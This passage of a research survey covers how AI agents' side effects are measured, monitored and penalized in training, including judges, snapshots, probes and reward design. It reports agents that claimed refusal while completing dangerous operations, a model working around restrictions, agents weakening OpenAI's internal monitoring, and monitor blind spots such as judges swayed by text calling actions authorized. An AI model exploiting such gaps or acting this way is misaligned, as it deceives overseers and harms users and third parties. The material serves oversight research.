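Researchers first tested attainable utility preservation at a larger scale in SafeLife, a benchmark introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells. For example, it may earn points for filling marked squares with living cells, while fragile green patterns that don't affect its score stand in the way.

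In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained small neural networks on four SafeLife tasks, usually for five million steps. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A second network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The next million steps went to learning how well the agent could pursue that goal. The agent then trained on the task reward minus the penalty. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 points to the score.

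| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% |
| Removing patterns, easy levels | About the same | About 75% |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Creating patterns, random new cells | 111% | 39% |

A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. It limited side effects well in the three static tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the task where new cells appear at random, the agent usually earned no reward, probably because the penalty also counted changes the agent hadn't caused.

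The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment where every episode used a new level, the most favourable setting lowered the side-effect score from 5.04 to 3.95 with almost no loss of reward, a useful reduction that still left most of the damage. The results also depended heavily on the penalty weight. On the easy pattern-creation task, raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but reward fell from 30.9 to 12.1. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving.

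Other SafeLife results were less encouraging. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* varied the weight of the side-effect penalty. Agents that created patterns could earn fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both, and all of them got a worse combined score than an agent that did nothing. For pattern removal, the weight made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Beyond that, reward collapsed before side effects fell, so no intermediate weight gave a good compromise. Navigation agents caused substantial side effects at every weight.

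These sweeps cast doubt on the usual way of choosing λ, which is to start high and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing damage as λ falls. Changing the measure of impact may help more than tuning λ further.

### Snapshots, permissions and forecasts

For a language-model agent working on a computer, the monitor can compare snapshots of files, permissions and database records saved before and after the run. This method uses the starting state as the reference, so it can wrongly attribute other people's changes to the agent. In a training sandbox the agent is usually the only user, which removes most of that problem. A developer could also leave an identical sandbox idle for the same length of time and subtract whatever changed there.

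The timing of the second snapshot matters too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, replays the correct solution and never restores the state the agent left. This didn't affect the benchmark's own runner, but a separate program that read the database afterwards got the correct solution's state instead of the agent's, so an agent that made no changes and only said goodbye passed.

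A snapshot can also be taken too early to capture delayed effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife averages the state over a series of steps after the episode ends because small disturbances may continue to spread. Similarly, an agent might schedule a job that deletes files at midnight, and a snapshot at the end of the rollout would show every file still in place. Some effects also occur outside the machine. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring an agent's surroundings, argues that such a system must cover remote as well as local state.

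Snapshots show what changed, but most changes on a successful run are ones the user wanted. The list of authorized changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* separates the two by drawing an authorization boundary:

side effects = changes the agent made − changes the user authorized

The calculation begins with the agent's own actions, so it doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. It also handles wanted irreversible actions better than reachability does. A payment the user requested may be irreversible, but it lies inside the boundary, so the agent receives no penalty. An unrequested change to a calendar entry counts as a side effect even if anyone could change it back.

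The two measures fail in different cases. If a user tells the agent to delete everything in a folder, forgetting that it contains a dataset, reachability would penalize the deletion because it is irreversible, but the authorization boundary would not because the user authorized it. The boundary also requires a correct list of what each task permits. Writing these lists is practical for a benchmark with a few hundred tasks but laborious for a large training set, and people sometimes disagree about what an instruction permits.

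A monitor can instead use a judge to forecast the consequences of a command. The judge doesn't need a list of every possible state because it can use general knowledge, for instance that build tools usually regenerate a folder called "cache" while a folder of interview recordings is probably irreplaceable. It can also consider effects that a local snapshot can't record, such as how recipients might react to an email. However, a forecast can be wrong, whereas a properly taken snapshot records what actually changed.

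### Calibrating a penalty with overseers

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing its auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer is anything that can give a proposed action a score, such as a small language model or a fixed rule. The penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

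where q_i(s, a) is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a designated safe action, such as deferring to a person. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U(s, a). The method then carries out the one with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). Because the formula keeps the absolute value, an action that the overseers rate as safer than a₀ also gets a penalty.

The method adjusts λ while the agent works. After each decision it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and compares it with a target α:

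new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

The step size η controls how fast λ moves. Harm raises λ and harmless decisions slowly lower it. Above some value λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in utility, so the method always chooses a₀ and the losses stop. This means that λ can't rise more than one step above λ̄, which limits how far total losses can exceed the target. If λ₀ is the starting value, then after T decisions

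average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

With λ̄ = 0.8, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the allowance above α is 9 percentage points after 100 decisions and 0.9 after 1,000.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. It requires that a₀ never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from a₀. In its basic form, the method must also receive the true loss after each decision. Random errors and limited delays weaken the bound only modestly, but a colleague may not discover a missing dataset for months, or may never report it. Because the guarantee covers only an average, a target of 5 percent permits one catastrophic deletion among many harmless decisions, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to very rare disasters. The method chooses among proposed actions during use and doesn't train the agent,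 so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that learns from the penalty.

In the main experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. The agent had a 50 percent chance of receiving a secret instruction to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch, and the least thorough patch served as a₀. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch using ten calls, each of which included four random files from the project. With a target of 5 percent, the method chose a flawed patch on 5.0 percent of problems and solved 14.3 percent. Always choosing a₀ solved 12.0 percent of problems with no flaws, while always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 percent but introduced flaws on 55.0 percent.

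The method met its target, but the overseers' scores added little. A random rule that chose the most thorough patch on one problem in eleven, and a₀ otherwise, would also select flawed patches about 5 percent of the time and solve about 13.5 percent of problems. The method's advantage over that rule is less than one percentage point, or two or three problems out of 300. The guarantee limits harm even when the overseers are poor, but the agent is then less useful.

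Results were better on a text adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. With a target of 15 percent, ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and reward was about the same as without oversight. A language model identified the violations, so the guarantee covered the model's judgments, which may differ from people's.

### Counterfactual harm

An impact penalty measures how much has changed, whereas harm usually means that somebody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. Let Y(a) be the outcome for one individual if the agent takes action a, with higher values being better, and let a′ be a reference action. Action a harms that individual if Y(a) is lower than Y(a′). The harm rate is the probability of this among individuals who share the same observed state x:

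HR(x; a, a′) = Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x)

A companion measure, the harm value, averages the size of the loss, counting unharmed individuals as zero. Li and colleagues discourage harm by subtracting a penalty, β · HR, from the outcome, where HR is the harm rate and β sets the penalty's strength. In their example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of these choices leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Choosing surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter.

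In the full-disk example, a hundred machines might look identical to the agent. On 95 of them, the dataset has a backup, and deleting it along with the cache helps a little by freeing more space. On the other five, it is the only copy. Deleting both folders therefore has a harm rate of 5 percent compared with clearing only the cache, even if the average outcome improves. This definition lets the monitor express a risk that depends on facts it can't observe.

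Estimating the harm rate is difficult because nobody observes the same patient both with and without surgery. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how strongly the two possible outcomes are correlated. If surgery is better by 1 point on average and each outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, their formula gives a harm rate of 36 percent when the outcomes are uncorrelated and 13 percent when their correlation is 0.9. The correlation can't be estimated from the data, so they recommend trying a range of values.

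The effects of two actions are easier to compare in software because a developer can restore a saved sandbox, run each action from exactly the same state and observe both results. This comparison captures changes inside the sandbox, but not how much a colleague would have needed a missing file.

### Can impact be measured without values?

Lindner and colleagues argue that no measure of impact can work without some notion of value. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. It will favour a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if the weight is high and may still produce toxic waste if it is low. Counting deleted bytes has the same flaw, since it penalises deleting a large, disposable cache more than deleting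 a small, valuable dataset.

A value-free impact penalty also discourages good side effects. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent need not avoid side effects that everyone likes. A designer can build values into the measure by choosing the auxiliary goals carefully or giving some states more weight than others, but this requires much of the work that a general impact penalty was meant to avoid.

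One reply is that the monitor can check whether the agent can restore a file and whether the user permitted its deletion, without deciding how valuable the file is. The first is largely a factual matter, and the second depends on what the user asked for. Reversibility also lets people inspect a change and apply their own values before deciding whether to keep it.

Asking whether an action was authorized and whether it can be reversed seems a reasonable way to decide which actions to flag, although it still requires some value judgments. For example, someone must decide how much time and money a restoration may take before the change counts as irreversible. The two questions are less helpful for setting the size of a penalty. Sending a thank-you note and publishing a password are both irreversible, and both are unauthorized if nobody asked for them. Penalizing the password more heavily requires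 a judgment about how much each action matters.

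## How a monitor detects side effects and what it misses

A monitor has to judge whether an action was authorized and whether anyone can reverse it, using only the evidence it receives. In the full-disk example, a monitor that receives the agent's commands can detect that the agent deleted a folder, but it may not have evidence of what the folder contained.

### What the monitor receives

A monitor usually receives a record of the rollout, which contains the user's instruction, each tool call with its arguments, the tool's output and the agent's final message. A developer can also give the monitor access to the state of the files, accounts and databases, ideally from both before and after the run. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin et al., 2026) collects both kinds of evidence by placing a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway logs every call, the tool's real result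 and the result the agent saw, which can differ from the real one when an attacker tampers with it.

The agent can distort some of this evidence more easily than the rest. It writes its own final message, so it could falsely claim to have cleared only the cache. A tool call shows what the agent tried to do, but the attempt may have failed. The state shows what changed. Feng and colleagues therefore base the verdict on the state when it is conclusive and on the tool calls otherwise. They use the final message only when the message itself is the harm, for example because it discloses a password.

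An agent's words can mislead a monitor. In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models dangerous instructions on a real operating system and compared each reply with the state of the machine. Depending on the model, the agent refused in words but completed the operation in 2.9 to 4.8 percent of runs. These cases made up roughly 5 to 8 percent of the dangerous operations the agents completed, and a monitor that read only the replies would have missed them.

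### Rule checkers, judges and probes

A rule checker converts the rollout into structured records and applies its rules to them. The program in *Task Success Is Not Enough* reduces each change to the tool, the action, the item and fields affected, and whether the change reaches anyone outside the organization, then compares it with the authorized changes. The output identifies the change that broke the rule, so a developer can see whether the agent picked the wrong item or did more than the user asked.

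To avoid a separate list for every task, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, attach the rules to the tools. Each tool declares whether it only computes something, reads the state, changes it in a way that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. The checker then applies the same conditions to every task:

- The agent must propose an irreversible action and wait for the user to confirm it.
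- It must read an item before changing it.
- It must not repeat a change that would create a duplicate, such as adding the same event to a calendar twice.

Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. On one set of test tasks, the checker found 94 cases where a small model deleted something or sent a message without confirming it with the user. The checker needed no judge or human labels to find them.

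Declarations work well for a tool with one purpose, such as deleting a calendar event. A shell is harder to describe because it can list a folder or erase a disk. Existing labels may not help much, since a census of 98,291 registered tools, cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, found them common but too coarse to show what a particular call does.

A judge reads a written definition of harm and the evidence, then writes a verdict, often with its reasons. Some judges can also gather evidence. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta built one with read-only access to the system the agent had worked on (*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, 2026). It lists conditions that would indicate harm and checks whether they hold. If it never finds the relevant evidence, it gives no verdict, and the researchers count this separately from a verdict of no harm.

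Judges can also identify where in a rollout the harm occurred. Setia and colleagues reproduced results from OS-Harm, a benchmark of 150 computer-use rollouts with human safety labels. In the 39 rollouts where both the benchmark's judge and a human annotator flagged a violation, they agreed on the step 77 percent of the time, and their choices were 0.85 steps apart on average.

A probe uses the agent model's activations instead of its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes each word. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, such as an estimated probability that the current action is destructive. The developer finds the weights by training the probe on activations from rollouts that people or programs have labelled. Since the probe can produce a score at every word, it can also indicate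 where a problem began.

A probe can detect only information that is present in the agent's activations. If the agent has never opened the dataset folder and has no reason to think it matters, its activations probably don't show that it is about to delete the only copy of the data. Probes therefore seem better suited to catching an agent that knowingly takes a risk than one that causes damage by accident. Wong and colleagues used probes to look for reward hacks, and none of the benchmarks discussed here measures how well a probe detects side effects.

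### Where detection fails

Some effects never appear in the log. A log might show that the agent ran a script called "cleanup" without error, but not that the script deleted the dataset. A log of browser clicks often shows even less than a log of commands. In one of Setia and colleagues' browser tasks, the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's card. The log showed that it had saved a card, but not that it had replaced one. Across the browser tasks, a judge that read the log caught 5 of 22 harms, while one that inspected the stored data caught 21.

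Inspecting the state can also miss harm. When an agent deleted some documents, the inspecting judge couldn't tell that they had ever existed because it had no snapshot from before the run, although the record contained the delete command. Other harms left the system unchanged. For instance, an agent might follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page without altering anything the judge could inspect later.

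A judge that inspects the state can miss effects that appear after the rollout ends. One task involved software that logs keystrokes, and its effect had not yet appeared when the judge looked. The record can help because it may contain the command that will cause the effect. A judge with access to both the record and the state caught both this case and the deleted documents. A rule checker could also flag every command that schedules a job or starts a background process, but many of those commands are legitimate.

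Harm to third parties is easy to miss because the people affected usually take no part in the rollout. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 169 of the 337 runs with unauthorized changes affected someone outside the organization, for example through a stray reply to a customer. The checker records that the message was sent but does not estimate how much harm it did. In a hypothetical case from Setia and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a presentation to an internal group whose membership list includes an outside address. The agent sends it, and the record looks routine. A judge would find the outside recipient only by looking up the list.

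Judges can also overlook sensitive information in a message they have read. *CI-Work* (2026) tests whether agents doing office work use confidential details they shouldn't. Its judge matched the human consensus in 88 percent of cases. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the judge missed a use of sensitive information that people noticed.

Unclear authority causes a different kind of error, because a monitor may detect exactly what changed but be unable to determine whether the user permitted it. The measured rate of unauthorized changes also depends heavily on the policy used to define them. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, counting only changes visible outside the organization halves the overall rate, to 7.6 percent of runs. Human reviewers examined 13 of the benchmark's deliberately ambiguous tasks and agreed that the agent needed to ask the user before acting on only 10 of them.

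A judge may also be too quick to treat an action as authorized. In Setia and colleagues' two environments with independently confirmed harms, the judge that read the record missed 31 harms. In 27 of these cases, its stated reasons mentioned authorization, the user's instructions or routine work. The researchers then added text to the prompt that described the work as authorized, leaving the agent's command and its result unchanged. The judge caught one case out of six with the added text, compared with four out of six without it, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a test (p = 0.24). The inspecting judge never saw the added text and caught all six. But a judge that doesn't see the conversation may miss permission that the user gave halfway through the task, since that permission may not appear anywhere else.

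A sequence of actions can cause damage even when each step looks acceptable. The agent with the full disk might move the dataset to a temporary folder, which is easy to undo, and later empty that folder, which is routine. A monitor that checks one command at a time could approve both.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, designed to work on its own for long periods, that sometimes worked around restrictions during limited internal use. Each step could look acceptable, but OpenAI would not have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

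OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI published neither a detection rate nor a false-flag rate, and replaying known failures provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also described the first version as deliberately conservative and said it was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

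Giving a judge the whole rollout also makes its task harder. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks judges to match each step of a computer-use rollout to a subgoal and decide whether the step made progress, which can mean tracking hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with human labels on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the human labels on which files the agent had read, whether its environment was intact and whether it had exhausted resources. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed all its instructions, which required tracking every action across a long log. Comparing snapshots avoids part of this difficulty, because a deleted dataset will be missing from the final snapshot however many steps the deletion took.

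A side effect can damage the monitor itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that two agents had weakened its internal monitoring during ordinary coding work.

### How accurate judges are

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well judges detect side effects. It used expert labels from AgentRewardBench, a collection of rollouts by web agents. The experts had marked 19 of the 292 rollouts tested as causing unintended side effects. Judges based on ordinary language models achieved F1 scores of 27 to 34 percent. F1 is high only when both precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of damaging rollouts that are flagged) are high. The judges' scores were low, though better than the roughly 12 percent they would have gotten by flagging every rollout.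 The same judges scored 84 to 90 percent at detecting pointless repetition.

With only 19 positive cases, a few different verdicts would change the side-effect scores noticeably. The judges also saw no screenshots and only shortened versions of the agent's reasoning and the final page, so better inputs might produce better scores. Still, the gap between side effects and repetition makes sense, because repetition is visible in the sequence of actions, whereas a judge can recognise a side effect only if it also knows what the task required.

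The published OS-Harm judge had similar results on the benchmark's "model misbehavior" category, which is the closest to accidental side effects. It flagged five of the eight unsafe rollouts and none of the other 42.

Figures are much higher in tests where the judge knows what to look for. Zhang and colleagues compared their automated verdicts with human labels on 351 cases, and the judge that used snapshots of the system disagreed with the labels on only 2.0 percent. However, the researchers had specified in advance what evidence would show that each dangerous instruction had succeeded. On an ordinary task, nobody knows beforehand which file the agent might damage, so this result shows that a judge can confirm a suspected harm but is much weaker evidence that it can find an unexpected one.

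Setia and colleagues compare different kinds of evidence most clearly because they used the same judge model and definition of harm throughout. The table shows the share of real harms that each arrangement caught, counting only rollouts that both judges gave a verdict on.

| Environment | Harms | Judge reads the record | Judge inspects the state | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
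| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |
| All | 127 | 60% | 78% | 86% |

The browser result makes the inspecting judge look somewhat better than it was, because that judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser rollouts. Each environment also used only one agent model, and the researchers did not repeat the judgments to see whether they were stable. But the two judges clearly made different mistakes. The inspecting judge caught 33 harms that the record-reading judge missed, and missed 10 that the record-reading judge caught.

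On OS-Harm, a single judge with both the record and access to the state caught 69 percent of the harms, compared with 77 percent for the two separate judges. The single judge also made an average of only 7.4 calls to gather evidence, while the judge that could only inspect the state made 18.5. The differences in harms caught were small in the other two environments, but the drop in effort was large. A judge that reads a plausible account of the rollout apparently does less to check it.

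Using two judges also produced more false flags. On the 86 harmless OS-Harm rollouts, the judge that read the record raised 6 false flags, the inspecting judge raised 14, and at least one of the two flagged 15 rollouts. Setia and colleagues suggest that an inspecting judge should have to base each suspicion on specific evidence and give no verdict when it can't, which might help it distinguish real damage from a system that merely looks untidy.

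Feng and colleagues tested guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe content. One of them, Qwen3Guard, detected 47 percent of the safety violations in their agent rollouts. After further training on data from the same benchmark, it detected 90 percent, and its overall accuracy rose from 67 to 93 percent. On a separate benchmark, the retrained model's accuracy was only 62 percent, so much of the improvement didn't carry over.

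The labels behind those figures came from programs that check evidence such as the final state, and Feng and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. Their procedure is also more likely to miss harm than to raise a false alarm. An agent that steers each test first reports whether the attack succeeded. The program must confirm a reported success, but a reported failure counts as safe without a check. Harm that the agent didn't notice would therefore be labelled safe in the data.

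None of these measurements involved an agent that had been rewarded for getting past the monitor, and accuracy can fall once that training begins.

### When damage is rare

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false flags if few rollouts cause damage. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 rollouts are damaging, and the monitor flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the clean ones. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 damaging rollouts. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct. In general, if p is the share of rollouts that are damaging, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, then

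share of flags that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The same monitor looks much better when damage is more common:

| Damaging rollouts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 4.1% | 369 | 480 | 43% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The middle row uses the rate of unauthorized changes among successful runs on the unambiguous tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. The rate during training could be higher or lower, depending on the agent and the tasks.

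A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common damaging rollouts are, so precision figures from benchmarks are hard to transfer. In OS-Harm, 61 of the 150 rollouts are unsafe. The benchmark's judge flagged 39 of those and 2 of the 89 safe ones, so 95 percent of its flags were correct. If the same detection and false-flag rates held where only 1 percent of rollouts were damaging, the judge would raise 64 correct flags and about 222 false ones per 10,000 rollouts, and only 22 percent of its flags would be correct. That estimate is rough because the false-flag rate is based on just two false flags.

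Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If 1 percent of rollouts are damaging, a monitor that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate.

When damage is rare, reducing false flags usually improves precision more than catching the last few damaging rollouts. In the first example, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent increases the share of flags that are correct from 15 to 17 percent. Lowering the false-flag rate from 5 to 1 percent instead increases that share to 48 percent. The higher detection rate still matters if the ten additional rollouts it catches contain the worst damage.

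A developer can also use the monitor to choose which rollouts to review. Reviewing the 585 flagged rollouts takes much less work than reviewing all 10,000, but it leaves out the ten damaging rollouts that the monitor missed. Disagreement between monitors can also help identify rollouts to review. On OS-Harm, Setia and colleagues' two judges agreed on 84 percent of the rollouts. Accepting only those shared verdicts lowered the error rate from 20 to 15 percent, but left the other 16 percent of rollouts for someone else to resolve.

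### Evaluators trained on outcomes

A step-level evaluator gives each step of a rollout its own verdict. Training one with human labels is expensive because people have to assess every step, so researchers have looked for ways to train evaluators from outcomes alone. These evaluators can help find mistakes that make a task fail, but they tend to miss side effects.

One established method scores a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking whether the continuations succeed. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a step can be wrong even if a correct answer is still possible afterwards. The method can miss side effects for the same reason. If an agent deletes a dataset and the build still passes, the method would give the deletion a good score.

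Fan and colleagues instead propose an evaluator that reads an attempt at a task, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the attempt succeeded. The evaluator's reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so it gets no direct reward for the step labels. The researchers hope that checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, so that training reinforces the checking.

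This worked well in mathematics, where one small model's F1 score for finding the first error in a solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2 percent. The same base model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step by a tool-using agent rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it left out an action or explored unproductively, and that such failures often can't be traced to a single invalid step.

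Their analysis shows when the method should lose strength. Let R be what the evaluator's internal representation contains before it starts to reason, Z its written reasoning, Y the true step labels and D the true outcome. They prove that

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the reasoning adds about the step labels. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning starts, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the evaluator's error rate, P_e. The last term, H(D | Y, R), is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the evaluator knew every step label.

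Suppose the outcome has one bit of uncertainty, like a coin toss, and the evaluator predicts it wrongly 10 percent of the time, so H_b(P_e) is about 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, the last term is 0, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the labels instead mark harmful side effects that don't affect success, knowing them leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The last term is then 1, and the lower bound is −0.47 bits, which is uninformative because the amount of information can't be negative anyway.

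Fan and colleagues didn't test side effects, but their reward leads to the same conclusion. Suppose two evaluators read the rollout in which the agent deleted the dataset and the build passed, and one labels the deletion harmful while the other labels it fine. If both predict that the task succeeded, both earn 1, so training doesn't favour the better label. Training could even favour the worse one, because an evaluator that detects the deletion may treat it as a sign of failure, predict the wrong outcome and earn 0. To detect side effects reliably, a step-level evaluator needs some training labels that depend on the damage as well as on the task's success.

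## How a monitor's verdict becomes a reward

A monitor's verdict affects what an agent learns only if the trainer acts on it. The trainer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of each flagged rollout, or a penalty that grows with the monitor's score. It can apply the penalty to the damaging action alone, or leave flagged rollouts out of training. The harness can also block the action before it runs. Whether any of these discourages damage depends on how much the damage helps the agent finish its task.

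### How large a penalty has to be

The fixed penalty is the easiest to analyse. Let s be the expected outcome reward of the clean route, and suppose the damaging route raises it by g. The monitor flags damaging rollouts at rate d and clean ones at rate f, and each flag costs λ. The expected rewards are then

clean route: s − fλ

damaging route: s + g − dλ

so the clean route pays better when

(d − f)λ > g

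In the version of the full-disk example where deleting the dataset raises the chance of a passing build from 50 to 80 percent, g is 0.3. If the monitor catches 90 percent of damaging rollouts and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, the penalty λ must exceed 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35. The penalty must be larger for a weaker monitor, and at the detection and false-flag rates of the published OS-Harm judge, λ must exceed about 0.49. If the monitor flags damaging and clean rollouts equally often, no penalty is large enough. Checking only a random tenth of the rollouts divides both rates by ten, so λ must be ten times as large.

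The condition doesn't depend on the dataset's value, so as long as a clean route exists, the developer only has to make the penalty outweigh what the agent gains. If the agent can finish the task only by causing damage, the developer must also decide what a lost dataset is worth, because λ then determines whether the agent should give up.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a related case in which the verdict of an unreliable checker is the whole reward. Under GRPO, they show, the average advantage of good solutions exceeds that of bad ones by

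(TPR − FPR)/σ

where TPR is the share of good solutions the checker accepts, FPR is the share of bad ones it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If TPR is higher than FPR, training improves the model, and random errors mostly just slow it down. If TPR is lower, training makes the model worse. The researchers confirmed this with a small model on Python tasks, using errors they had added artificially.

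In their setting, a checker only has to be better than chance because bad solutions have no other source of reward, but a damaging rollout can also earn reward for completing the task. At λ = 0.4 and g = 0.3, the detection rate d must exceed the false-flag rate f by more than 0.75. With d at 80 percent and f at 10 percent, the difference is only 0.70, so the agent would still get more reward by deleting the dataset.

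A penalty for wrong actions can be too small to discourage them. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates a cyberattack in which the agent can isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Each correct measure adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 0.5, up to a cap for each category. An agent therefore gains on average from any measure with more than a one-in-three chance of being correct, and once it reaches the cap, further mistakes in that category lose no more points. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong measure in 97 percent of episodes and earned an average of 3.46 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72 percent of episodes and earned 2.76, partly because it also found fewer of the correct targets. Barnes tested finished models, but training an agent on this reward would encourage it to act like GPT-5.2.

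### The four rollouts again

In the earlier example where deletion does not affect the build, the four attempts were a clean success, a damaging success, a clean failure and a damaging failure. With perfect detection and λ = 0.4, their rewards are 1, 0.6, 0 and −0.4, which average 0.3. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from other ways of handling a flagged rollout.

| Flagged rollouts | Clean success | Damaging success | Clean failure | Damaging failure |
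|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their reward | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lose 0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Lose 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Get a reward of 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Don't count | +0.5 | No update | −0.5 | No update |

With a penalty of 0.4, the damaging success still has an advantage of +0.3, so training makes the deletion more likely, although it reinforces the clean success more strongly. For a penalty of λ, the damaging success's advantage in this group is 0.5 − λ/2, which stays positive until λ reaches 1.

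This is consistent with the incentive condition, which any positive λ satisfies here because g is 0. The condition compares the average reward of the two routes, while an advantage belongs to one rollout. The deletion occurs in both damaging rollouts, whose advantages of +0.3 and −0.7 average −0.2. The clean rollouts average +0.2, so on balance training makes deletion less likely. The damaging success has a positive advantage because the build passed, and the trainer gives every step of the rollout the same credit for that.

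The balance holds on average over many groups, but a single group can still reinforce deletion. Suppose only one of the four rollouts deletes the dataset, and it is one of two successes. The rewards are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, so the deletion gets an advantage of +0.2, and no failed rollout that also deleted the dataset offsets it. If the agent rarely deletes anything, other groups may take a long time to correct this.

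A developer might therefore want λ to be large enough to discourage every damaging success. In a large group where both routes succeed at rate s and a share p of the rollouts cause damage, this requires

λ > (1 − s)/(1 − p)

For the four rollouts, where s and p are both one half, the threshold is 1. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and causes damage in 5 percent of rollouts, the threshold is about 0.11. So a modest penalty becomes more effective as the agent gets better at its task.

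WorkArena sets the reward of flagged rollouts to zero, so a success that causes damage earns no more than a failure. However, an agent that is going to fail anyway loses no reward by causing damage.

### Scores, single actions and dropped rollouts

If the monitor returns a score between 0 and 1, the trainer can subtract λ times the score. The incentive condition is the same, except that average scores replace the flag rates. If damaging rollouts score 0.9 on average and clean ones 0.2, λ has to exceed 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

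Unlike a flag, a score can reflect how serious the damage is or how confident the monitor is. But small differences in score also become differences in reward. If all sixteen rollouts pass the build without causing damage, and a judge scores them between 0.1 and 0.3, training will reinforce whatever happened to get the better scores. Treating every score below some threshold as zero would remove much of this noise.

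A penalty on the whole rollout also penalizes the useful commands in it. The trainer could instead leave the outcome advantages unchanged and subtract 0.4 only from the delete command's advantage. In the damaging success, that command would get +0.1 and every other step +0.5. In the damaging failure, it would get −0.9 and the other steps −0.5. The delete command would average −0.4, which discourages it twice as strongly as the whole-rollout penalty did, and the other commands would not be penalized for the deletion.

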